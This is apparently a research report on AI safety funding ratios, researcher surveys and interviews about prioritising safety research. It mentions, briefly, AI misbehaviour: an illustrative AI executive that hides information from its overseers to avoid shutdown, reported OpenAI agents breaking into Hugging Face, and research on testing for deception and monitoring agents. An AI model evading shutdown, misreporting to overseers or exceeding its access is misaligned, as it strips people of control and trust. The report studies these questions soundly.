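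Two calculations come close to the figure. The first counts only public money for university research as safety funding. The NSF's programme on safe machine learning offered $20 million across 2023 and 2024, or $10 million a year, and private AI investment in 2023 was about 10,400 times that. This would suit Russell's interest in academic and government resources, though there's no evidence that anyone calculated the figure this way. The second divides corporate AI investment in 2025 by $55 million, the lowest estimate for fundamental safety research, which gives about 10,600. Both calculations compare a broad total for AI investment with a very narrow total for safety funding. Anyone using the figure should state which category of safety research it covers, and should probably not use it for "AI safety" in general.

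*Couldn't the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on...*, a forum post from 2017, suggests a much lower ratio, with AI research getting something like 100 times the funding of AI safety research. The safety field spent around $10 million that year, so AI research would have received about $1 billion. That seems low for a year in which private AI companies raised $25.7 billion, about 2,500 times what the safety field spent. Comparing research with research, as the post does, is better than comparing grants with share sales, but its ratio is best read as a rough guess.

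### A year of budgets against a day of spending

The *State of AI Report* is a yearly slide deck from Air Street Capital, Nathan Benaich's investment firm. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), the essay that launched the October 2025 edition, calls safety budgets "anemic". It claims that the 11 major US safety organisations would together spend $133 million in 2025, less than the leading AI labs "burn in a day".

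If the claim is right, the ratio is at least 365 to one, because labs that spend more than $133 million a day spend more than $48.5 billion a year. That minimum is lower than the 610-to-one ratio of private investment to safety grants. The claim sounds more extreme than it is because it compares a day of lab spending with a year of safety funding.

Whether the claim is true depends on the word "burn". Investors normally use it to mean the cash a company spends beyond its income. In that sense the claim is doubtful. Anthropic's fundraising and cash balance imply that it had burned only about $10 billion from its founding to its 2026 stock market filing, so the other labs would have had to burn nearly all of the $48.5 billion in a single year. But the report's summary, as quoted in a listing for Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025), refers to what leading labs "collectively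 spend", and total spending could more easily reach that amount.

Even then, the AI startups alone might not have spent enough to make the claim true. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, or about $45 million a day, a third of the required amount. The claim is comfortably true if we include Google and Meta, which also build leading models. The four big technology companies' capital expenditure of $410 billion comes to $1.1 billion a day, more than eight times the safety organisations' yearly budget, although some of it is unrelated to AI.

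The $133 million is less than a quarter of the $566 million in safety grants for the same year. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one covers only the budgets of 11 American organisations. It excludes smaller American organisations, organisations in other countries, and safety teams inside companies.

As an investor in AI companies, Benaich has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little money goes to safety. A more likely problem than bias is that the comparison works better as a one-line summary than as the basis for a calculation.

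The launch essay for the October 2026 edition doesn't update the comparison. Its safety section discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the debate among lab leaders over slowing down, but gives no budget for safety organisations.

Its other figures do allow a rough update. The planned $733 billion of capital expenditure comes to $2 billion a day, slightly more than the $1.85 billion that all private safety funders expect to give in the whole of 2026. Benaich also reports that by late summer OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year, or nearly $290 million a day. If their costs are at least half their revenue, the two companies now spend more in a day than the 11 organisations planned to spend in 2025.

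A better count of budgets may be coming. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an effort for MATS Research, over several weeks in spring 2026, to find every organisation working on AI safety and determine or estimate its headcount and yearly spending. According to the notes, MATS Research will probably publish the results. They rely almost entirely on public information and describe the field just before the large grants of 2026, so they should make a useful baseline.

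### Common errors

Private investment in AI in 2025 was 610 times the total of all safety grants. This ratio is a convenient baseline for showing how much each mistake matters.

Comparing a running total with a single year distorts the ratio. Manifund's Trace database listed $3.5 billion of safety funding across all years by November 2026. Dividing one year of private AI investment by that total gives about 100 to one, a sixth of the correct ratio. Dividing all private AI investment from 2017 to 2025, about $1.06 trillion, by the safety grants for 2025 alone gives 1,900 to one, which is too high.

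Most investment in Anthropic pays for building and running commercial models, so it should not be counted as safety funding. Anthropic can end up in lists of safety organisations because it describes its purpose in terms of responsible AI development. *AI Safety* (2026), from the market research seller New Market Pitch, names it first among the top AI safety startups. Moving just one of Anthropic's 2025 funding rounds, worth $13 billion, from the investment side to the safety side would cut the ratio from 610 to about 24. Anthropic's own spending on safety, perhaps $0.44 billion in 2025, belongs in the broadest safety total, not among the grants.

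A milder version of the error is to count every company that sells safety products. According to New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, such startups raised about $626 million in 2025, up from $369 million in 2024. The total must leave out Anthropic, whose $13 billion round alone was 20 times larger. The firm's safety category includes LMArena, which ranks chatbots, and companies that sell security software to businesses. Some of the startups do safety research, such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability, but funding rounds don't show how much these startups spend on it. Adding the $626 million to the grants would lower the ratio from 610 to about 290.

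It would be wrong to say that AI research gets 720 times as much money as AI safety if the 720 came from capital expenditure, because cloud companies use many of their data centres to serve customers. Spread over six years, the $410 billion of capital expenditure comes to about $68 billion a year. If half of the data centres' use were for AI research, that half would cost about $34 billion a year, or 60 times the safety grants rather than 720. The one-half share is made up for illustration, and the calculation ignores assets from earlier years.

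The usual method counts the whole of a multi-year grant in one year. If half of the $566 million for 2025 consisted of three-year grants, only a third of that half would belong to 2025. The total would fall to about $377 million and the ratio would rise to about 910. A full count would also include the 2025 instalments of grants from earlier years. If funding were steady, the two corrections would roughly cancel out. But safety funding has been growing quickly, so the older instalments are smaller and the usual method makes the ratio look lower than it is.

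### Counting papers instead of money

Counting research papers is one way to compare safety work with other AI work without financial data. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimates that about 2% of AI papers concern safety. That is about 49 other AI papers for each safety paper, a far smaller gap than in any of the nine funding ratios.

The gap is smaller in papers than in dollars partly because most AI investment goes to chips, salaries and sales, and doesn't lead to papers. Academics can also write safety papers on university salaries, which counts of safety grants don't include.

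The 2% also depends on the search method. The Observatory uses software to sort papers by their text, which is the only practical way to handle a literature this large. A simple keyword search would do badly, because "alignment" can refer to matching images or DNA sequences, and "safety" appears in papers about factory robots. A trained classifier copes better with such cases, but small errors matter a lot when the category it's looking for is rare:

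measured share = r × t + f × (1 − t)

Here t is the true share of safety papers, r is the fraction of them that the software finds, and f is the fraction of other papers that it wrongly labels as safety. Suppose it finds 80% of safety papers and mislabels 1% of the rest. A measured share of 2% then means a true share of about 1.3%, and roughly half of the papers labeled as safety are mislabeled. If it instead finds 60% and mislabels 0.2%, the true share is about 3%. These error rates are invented, but they are small enough to be realistic, so "between 1% and 3%" is a safer summary than "2%".

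A classifier's results also depend on how safety is defined. Work on making image recognition robust to odd inputs counts under a broad definition but probably not under one limited to catastrophic risks. Grants pose the same problem, but with papers the software also has to infer the purpose from the wording, so adding a sentence about safety to a capabilities paper could change its label.

Publication habits bias safety's share of AI papers in both directions. Stanford HAI reports that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models and that developers increasingly withhold training code and details of their data. This secrecy can make safety's share of papers higher than its share of research, as it can with counts of company publications. But AI papers also include many studies that apply existing methods, for example to spot crop diseases. These studies lower safety's share even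 though they don't make AI systems more powerful.

There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate with the same scope. The AI Index for 2026 counts papers on responsible AI, a category too broad to replace the 2% figure. Combining the two in one time series would show a jump in safety research that never happened.

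## What surveys of AI researchers say about the priority of safety

In October 2023, 70% of the 1,329 AI researchers who answered a survey question about safety research said society should give it a higher priority, up from just under half in 2016. Survey teams have asked AI researchers this question four times, and the 2023 answers seem to be the newest published. The teams did not ask how much money safety research should get, and all four surveys came before safety funding grew quickly in 2025 and 2026.

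### The four surveys

All four teams invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues, mainly the machine learning conferences NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML.

| Fieldwork | Who received an invitation | Responses | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May to June 2016 | 1,634 authors from NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| September to October 2019 | 3,030 people: authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2018, plus participants in the 2016 survey | 524 | 17% |
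| June to August 2022 | About 4,271 authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 18,459 authors from six AI venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They defined AI safety research by its aim of reducing risk, as the 2023 survey later did. Their examples included research on long-term existential risks, policy research, and formal verification (mathematically proving that a system behaves as specified). They asked how much society should prioritize this research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", offering five answers from "much less" to "much more".

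Published figures for the share of respondents who wanted safety to have a higher priority in 2016 range from 47% to 49%. In the 2017 paper, the relevant answers in the table add up to 47%, but the main text gives 48%. The difference is probably due to rounding, since all the percentages in the table add up to only 99. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, later recalculated the share as 49%, with fewer people choosing "about the same". The group doesn't explain the change, but the two calculations may include different people, since the 2017 paper counts 352 respondents in its main text and 406 in its check for bias.

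The 2019 survey covered trust, military uses of AI and publication norms as well as safety. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 68% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. They compared this with 47% for 2016, which matches the original table. Although 524 people took the survey, the 68% comes from the 284 who answered this question. Leaving out the eight who chose "I don't know", an answer the other surveys didn't offer, raises the figure to 70%.

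In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 69% of respondents said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it currently does. The survey used the same definition and question as in 2016. It closed in early August, about four months before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot boom can't explain the rise since 2016.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues expanded the survey from two venues to six and offered each participant $50. They found that 70% of respondents thought AI safety research should be prioritized more, almost unchanged from the year before. Adding venues probably made little difference, because researchers from the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, held very similar opinions to the full sample on the questions the team checked.

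| Survey | Much less | Less | About the same | More | Much more | More or much more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, as first published | 5% | 6% | 41% | 35% | 12% | 47% |
| 2016, recalculated in 2022 | 5% | 8% | 38% | 35% | 14% | 49% |
| 2019 (plus 3% "I don't know") | 1% | 4% | 24% | 38% | 30% | 68% |
| 2022 | 2% | 9% | 20% | 35% | 33% | 69% |
| 2023 | About 8% with "less" | See left | 22% | See right | See right | 70% |

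The paper on the 2023 survey shows the full distribution only as a chart. The 22% comes from *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*, a short summary of the results by America's New Majority Project, and the 8% is the remainder. The summary also gives the increase since 2016 as 31 points, which must be a mistake because it would make the 2016 figure 39%, lower than in any published version. The increase was 21 to 23 points.

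### What changed after 2016

The growth in support between 2016 and 2022 came entirely from the "much more" answer, which rose from 14% to 33%. The share who chose "more" stayed at 35%, and the share who chose "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. Most supporters chose "more" in 2016, but by 2022 they were almost evenly split between "more" and "much more".

The 20-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so fewer people answered this one than took the survey. But even if only 150 people had answered it each time, random sampling error would explain a difference of at most about 11 points, at the usual 95% confidence level.

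The surveys can't show whether individual researchers changed their minds. Machine learning grew quickly in those years, and many authors at the 2021 conferences weren't yet publishing in 2015. If newcomers cared more about safety than established researchers did, support would have risen even if nobody's opinion changed. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted people who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys, to compare their answers over time. That comparison could help answer this, but the group's page of 2022 results doesn't include it.

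The timing of the rise is also unclear. Judging by the figures, it appears to have been complete by 2019, but the definition of safety research was different that year.

### Differences in the definition

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues described safety research as work on making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend. Their examples were making algorithms interpretable, helping systems cope with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and matching systems' behaviour to what the operator really wants. They left out existential risk and policy research, and they didn't exclude work that mainly improves capabilities.

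Safety research defined this way is probably easier to support, since a company that sells a driving system wants it to work in unfamiliar weather, whatever the company thinks about the dangers of AI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition may account for some of the increase since 2016.

Support was still 69% in the 2022 survey, which went back to the 2016 definition, so the new definition can't explain the whole increase from 2016 to 2022. It may have made the increase appear earlier, though. Perhaps support under the old definition was only 60% in 2019 and kept rising until 2022. Alternatively, researchers may have a general attitude to "AI safety" and pay little attention to the exact definition.

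In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested whether adding an example to the definition changed respondents' answers. They randomly gave some respondents the old definition and others a version that also listed finding and reducing biases in AI models to make decisions fair. The two groups' average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.564), so the team combined the responses.

If the groups were about equal in size, this result means the difference is unlikely to exceed about 0.14 standard deviations. This is good evidence that mentioning bias doesn't change support much. But both versions kept the rule that safety research must aim mainly at reducing risk and the example of existential risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have responded to the 2019 definition.

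Another part of the 2019 survey suggests what respondents may have had in mind. Zhang and colleagues asked them to rate from 0 to 3 how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 issues over the next decade. Fairness in criminal justice came first with an average of 2.59, followed by the safety of autonomous vehicles and the prevention of critical failures, such as a regional power cut. Making sure AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" came tenth, with 2.35.

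The averages are close together, so researchers considered nearly all of these issues important. But given the ranking, the 68% may not have been thinking mainly of the problems that the largest safety foundations fund. Some probably wanted more work on reliable cars and fair sentencing software.

### What "more priority" means

Prioritizing a kind of research can mean funding it, but also hiring more people to do it, giving it more computing power, or accepting more papers about it at conferences. The 2019 question gave the tech industry, academia and governments as examples of who might set the priority, while the other surveys referred only to "society". A researcher who thinks AI companies should test their products more carefully could answer "more" without wanting foundations or taxpayers to spend anything.

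Summaries can easily lose this distinction. For instance, America's New Majority Project presents the 2023 result as 70% saying that there needs to be more research. That is a reasonable guess at what many respondents meant, but it isn't what they were asked. Saying that 70% want more funding would be even further from the question.

The question also didn't ask respondents what society should do less of to make room for safety research, and people tend to favour more of a good thing when they don't have to give anything up for it. The answers don't show how much more respondents wanted, since "more" could mean an extra tenth or ten times as much.

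A related question in the AI Impacts surveys asks researchers to compare a safety problem with other problems in AI. Respondents read an argument by Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system might pursue its stated goal at the expense of things people care about but forgot to include. In 2022, 58% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 27% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, while 40% thought it was less valuable.

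These answers are compatible with wide support for safety research. A researcher could think that a neglected subject should get more effort than it does now, but still less than most other subjects. Russell's problem is also just one part of safety research, and some respondents may have thought it was too early to work on it. In 2016, only about 8% called the problem more valuable than others, so views on this question have moved in the same direction as views on priority.

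Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current speed. Since 70% wanted safety research to have more priority, many of those supporters must not have favored a slowdown.

The baseline also moves, because each survey asked people to compare their preferred priority for safety research with its current one. Support can therefore grow while the share answering "more" stays flat at 70%. Suppose a researcher thought in 2016 that safety research should have five times its budget. The field spent about $6.6 million that year, so the researcher wanted about $33 million. In 2023 the three main safety funders alone gave roughly $80 million. If the researcher still answered "more" that year, the amount they wanted must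 have at least doubled.

A respondent might judge priority by safety's share of all AI research instead of its budget. If capabilities research grew as fast as safety research, that respondent could give the same answer every year without changing their opinion. Nobody told respondents how much safety research was getting, so some may have had only a vague idea of the baseline.

For the same reason, the 2023 result can't be applied directly to 2026. Some researchers who wanted more in 2023 may think the recent growth in safety funding is enough. Others may want much more after incidents such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Only a new survey could show which group is larger.

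### Who doesn't answer

About 85% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 didn't respond. That is fairly normal for a large survey of experts, but it leaves plenty of room for bias if people who care about safety are more likely to take part. A simple formula shows how large the bias would have to be to matter:

support among everyone invited = r × s + (1 − r) × n

With a 15% response rate and 70% support among respondents, overall support would fall below half only if support among non-respondents were below about 46%, at least 24 points lower than among respondents. If non-respondents were 10 points less supportive, overall support would be 61.5%.

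The survey teams checked for bias by comparing public information about respondents and non-respondents. In 2016, respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). In 2019, 33% of respondents were doctoral students, compared with 20% of non-respondents, and respondents were more likely to work in academia. The surveys therefore give somewhat too much weight to junior academics.

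In 2023, people in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, but this probably had little effect on the result. If 30% of the people invited worked in industry and their support was 10 points lower than everyone else's, they would make up about 18% of respondents, and correcting for this would lower overall support by just over one point.

Women were also less likely to respond in 2023, at 66% of the average rate. This may bias the result slightly in the other direction, because in 2019 men rated the priority of safety research about half a point lower than other respondents did on a five-point scale, after adjusting for workplace, region and familiarity with the subject. But only about one in ten of the researchers invited in 2023 were women, so any correction would again be small.

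Differences in attitude are harder to rule out, because nobody can look up a non-respondent's opinion of AI safety. The teams tried to limit this by keeping their invitations vague. In 2023 the emails described the topic as "the future of AI progress", but they also linked to earlier surveys, whose findings on human extinction had attracted a lot of press coverage. A researcher who found that coverage silly might well have ignored the email. Any bias therefore probably makes support for safety research look higher than it is.

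The $50 payment should have made the sample more representative, since it gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. In a pilot, people offered money responded at a substantially higher rate than those offered nothing. Few respondents seem to have been enthusiasts, as only 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. On average, respondents answered 96% of the opinion questions they saw, leaving little room for people to skip the safety question selectively.

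Another reason for some caution is that Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder of AI safety research, helped pay for the 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys. There is no sign that this affected the results. The teams published their questions, and AI Impacts has released anonymised answers from 2022 and 2023 for anyone to reanalyse. But the finding would be more convincing if a team without ties to safety funders repeated it.

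The invitation lists also leave out many people who work on AI. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers who develop products may rarely publish at the top conferences. This matters more as companies keep more of their work secret. The surveys are good evidence about people who publish AI research, but weaker evidence about staff at the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Surveys since 2023

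No newer survey asking the same question seems to have been published. AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024 and an explanation of the survey's methods in October 2025, but neither involved surveying researchers again.

The closest newer evidence is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). The survey was probably run in the second half of 2024, because the texts participants read included an essay from June of that year. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (10%) took part. They rated nine statements that Field had developed from objections AI researchers raised in earlier interviews.

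About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. These results fit the earlier surveys, but being concerned about a risk isn't the same as wanting more research on it, so the 77% doesn't show that support for safety research has reached a new high.

Field's sample is also small, and about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship programme in Cambridge. Even if all of them agreed with the statement about catastrophic risks, about 75% of the other respondents did too, so the safety researchers had little effect on the total. The low response rate is a bigger concern.

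Field also found that a third of participants had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check directly. Participants who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least concerned. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, so teaching sceptics the terms might not change their minds.

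The 2019 survey found only a weak link between researchers' familiarity with safety research and the priority they gave it. Each additional point on a five-point familiarity scale was associated with an increase of about 0.1 points in priority, and this wasn't statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

Other recent expert surveys cover different questions. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists which safety topics were most promising, not how much priority the whole field should get. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could track changes in opinion well because it surveys experts repeatedly, but it is mainly a forecasting project. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's eighth wave covered topics such as the arrival of human-level AI and the effect of AI on society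 by 2040. Adding the priority question to a panel like this would be a cheap way to update the series.

### Support for safety research and belief in catastrophe

Many researchers who want more safety research don't think a catastrophe is likely. In 2023 the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 5%. About 38% put it at 10% or higher. Since 70% wanted safety research to have more priority, at least about 32% must have wanted this while putting the chance below 10%.

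Support for safety research hasn't closely followed these estimates over time either. The median estimate was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while support rose by about 20 percentage points. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or higher fell from 48% to 38%, but support stayed about the same.

Researchers can have good reasons to prioritize safety research even if they think human extinction is unlikely. Even a 5% chance of extinction would justify a lot of research to reduce it, and the definition of safety research also covers far more than extinction. In 2023, 86% of survey respondents thought that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

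Field's results show the same pattern within a single group. About 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. These respondents may think that public warnings exaggerate the danger but that the people who build AI systems should still take it seriously.

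## What interviews with AI researchers add

About 70% of the AI researchers who answered surveys in 2022 and 2023 wanted safety research prioritized more, but only about 2% of AI papers concern safety. Interviews help explain the gap. In the largest interview study, from early 2022, more than half of the researchers accepted an argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. Of those who discussed working on the problem, fewer than a third were interested or already working on it. The rest mostly had other research plans or skills, or didn't see the problem as theirs to solve. Interviewers have rarely asked about money, so it's unclear how far more funding would close the gap.

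### Gates's 97 interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT came out. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to the conferences NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were outside recommendations. Gates published 11 of the interviews early, including the five with recommended researchers, in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). Gates contacted these 11 researchers by cold email and paid them.

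Two thirds of the 97 researchers interviewed worked only in academia, 38 were doctoral students, and 87 were men. Their median age was about 30, judging by when they finished university. Like the surveys, the interviews therefore mostly reflect the opinions of fairly junior academics.

Gates began with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI, then asked whether and when AI would be able to do all current human jobs. About 75% of the researchers said at some point in the interview that it eventually would. Some of the others couldn't see it happening given AI's progress at the time, but they have probably changed their minds since.

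Gates introduced the alignment problem by describing an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers find it hard to turn such wishes into a mathematical goal. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

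Gates also asked about the argument from instrumental incentives, which is that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous. In the example, which continues the same story, people keep shutting down the AI chief executive. This disrupts its plans, so it leaves information out of a memo to the people who approve its decisions. Nobody has given it a wish to survive, but staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

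Both claims combine a prediction with a judgement about danger. A researcher could agree that AI systems will fail to do what their designers intended but expect the results to be annoying rather than dangerous, so "valid" or "invalid" alone loses some information.

An assistant labelled most of the answers, with some help and corrections from Gates, who didn't check every label. The analysis counted researchers as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point in the conversation, even if they also called it invalid. This rule matters a lot:

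| Argument | Researchers with an answer | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point | Never called it invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment problem | 95 | 55 (58%) | 58 (61%) | 37 (39%) |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 (60%) | 51 (56%) | 40 (44%) |

At least 18 researchers called the alignment argument both valid and invalid. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have accepted only part of the claim. Depending on how these answers are counted, either 58% of researchers accepted the argument or at most 39% accepted it without reservation. A fair summary is that about half accepted it, many of them with doubts.

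Some researchers rejected the alignment argument because they expected engineers to solve such problems in the normal course of development or catch them in testing before release. Others thought that designers wouldn't choose such a crude goal, that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned, or that people have alignment problems too and society copes. Researchers mostly answered the argument about instrumental incentives by saying that designers would avoid creating the incentive, or that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI.

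Many of these objections assume that someone will do safety work. A researcher who expects careful testing to catch dangerous faults could consistently want more safety research and still reject the claim that AI will be dangerous.

About 57% of computer vision researchers rejected the alignment argument, compared with 30% of reinforcement learning researchers, perhaps because those in reinforcement learning often see systems exploit badly chosen goals. But each group had only about 19 people. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, although the analysis covered many such correlations, and some will have appeared by chance.

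### Interest in doing the work

Gates also asked many of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who gave some answer, 13 were potentially interested and three already worked on it. Gates tended to skip the question with people who rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive, to avoid frustrating them, so the share interested was probably lower in the full sample.

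Among the 50 researchers with usable answers to both questions, those who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested or already involved in working on the problem (12 of 37, or 32%) as those who didn't accept it (four of 13, or 31%). Two thirds of those who accepted the argument still said no to working on the problem. The comparison doesn't show that arguments have no effect, because the 13 who didn't accept it were probably more open to the subject than most sceptics, or Gates wouldn't have asked them about working on it.

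In late July 2022, roughly five months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions at work.

The 51% figure is weak evidence that anyone's behaviour changed, because the question was about beliefs and didn't cover how those beliefs had changed. Researchers who had never called the alignment argument valid were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had (about 60% compared with about 45%). Some in the first group may have found the conversation interesting and come away with better objections.

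The 15% figure is more relevant, but nobody checked what these researchers did, and a "new action" could be anything from reading an article to starting a project. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have done the same without the interview. They might also have answered to please the interviewer, who was the one asking. Gates suspects that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects how open people are, regardless of how persuasive the arguments are.

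None of the 11 people who had expressed interest in alignment and answered the follow-up reported any new action at work. If the true rate were 15%, this would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that stated interest predicts what people do, but the study shows no sign that it does.

### Disagreements among safety researchers

People who work on AI safety agree there is a problem but disagree about how to solve it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with safety specialists, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean, who worked at the safety lab FAR.AI, chose interviewees partly for their variety of opinions and backgrounds, and partly because they were senior or easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, although several interviewees criticised it.

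Mechanistic interpretability, the most detailed kind of interpretability research, was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two against. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, and four favoured work on governance. These numbers are minimums because not every subject came up in every interview.

The disagreement over interpretability was partly about time. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered it the only way to rule out deception by an AI. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thought that black-box tests could provide up to 85% of what the field needs, and that interpretability might reach 100% with breakthroughs, but that there probably wasn't time to wait for them.

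Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the AI safety field had relied too much on abstract arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Two of the eight wanted more contact with universities. Safety researchers often publish on their own web forums, which is fast, but their work then gets less peer review and is less likely to attract other machine learning researchers.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues examine this community from the outside. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads the forums, takes a job at an AI company and later realises how much the community has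 influenced their career and public debate.

If this description is right, many people find safety work through a community rather than their university department, and established researchers can easily miss the work. The paper doesn't test whether the community discourages outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers left behind academia's problems, and perhaps some of its strengths, by building a separate intellectual world.

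In McLean's interviews, Richard Ngo criticised the AI safety field for focusing too much on gaining power. His examples included raising lots of money and favouring people who already worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. If he is right, a mainstream researcher with a good proposal might find it harder to get safety funding than the grant totals suggest. This is one person's impression, and grant records could test it.

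### What specialists would fund

O'Brien and colleagues' survey of safety specialists gives the most direct evidence on what researchers think money could achieve. They invited 515 people, mainly people who had published in the relevant areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the parts of the field they knew and rated research areas within them from 1 to 5.

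An area counted as important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage. It counted as tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for importance and tractability to get a score out of 25. Of the 105 areas, 76 had enough ratings to rank.

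| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
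| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 10–11 |
| 73 | Model robustness and oracle protection | 3.00 | 2.67 | 8.00 | 3–4 |
| 74 | Double descent: why very large networks can still generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

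An area's exact rank means little when only three or four people rated it. If one rater had scored the importance of the weapons tests one point lower, the tests would have dropped from second place to fifth. The high score for monitoring AI agents is more reliable because nine people rated it and largely agreed. The score of 18.59 for detecting hidden abilities in models, which came sixth, is also more reliable because 16 people rated it.

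Specialists preferred practical tests and monitoring to theory, and put general theories of deep learning last, though this overall pattern is clearer than the exact ranking. The preference is awkward for anyone who wants more fundamental safety research, although designing a test that works on many models is fundamental too. The method also favours quick results, because it rates research by what $10 million can achieve in two years, so a theory that needs ten years of work scores badly.

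Several areas of security scored high on importance and low on tractability. Controlling access to AI systems, for example, got 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think such work probably needs larger programmes over more years, so a low tractability rating can mean that $10 million is too little rather than that money wouldn't help.

The results for interpretability were mixed, as in McLean's interviews. Checking and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, but analysing the features and circuits inside networks, which is central to mechanistic interpretability, ranked 60th. The seven people who rated the importance of that analysis disagreed strongly.

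Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. This optimism should carry less weight because the survey's introduction said that the results would help guide funders, and many respondents were rating areas close to their own work. But they still did not call every area promising.

Of the 31 respondents who prioritised the top-ranked areas concerned with anticipating dangerous abilities, five (16%) wrote that the main obstacle to this work was a lack of funding for talented people. Respondents were not asked about pay or hiring, so others may have agreed without saying so. One respondent wanted support for independent researchers and university labs to work with the most advanced models. O'Brien and colleagues also describe a shortage of researchers with the right technical skills, and recommend training programmes and subsidised access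 to models.

### Researchers inside AI companies

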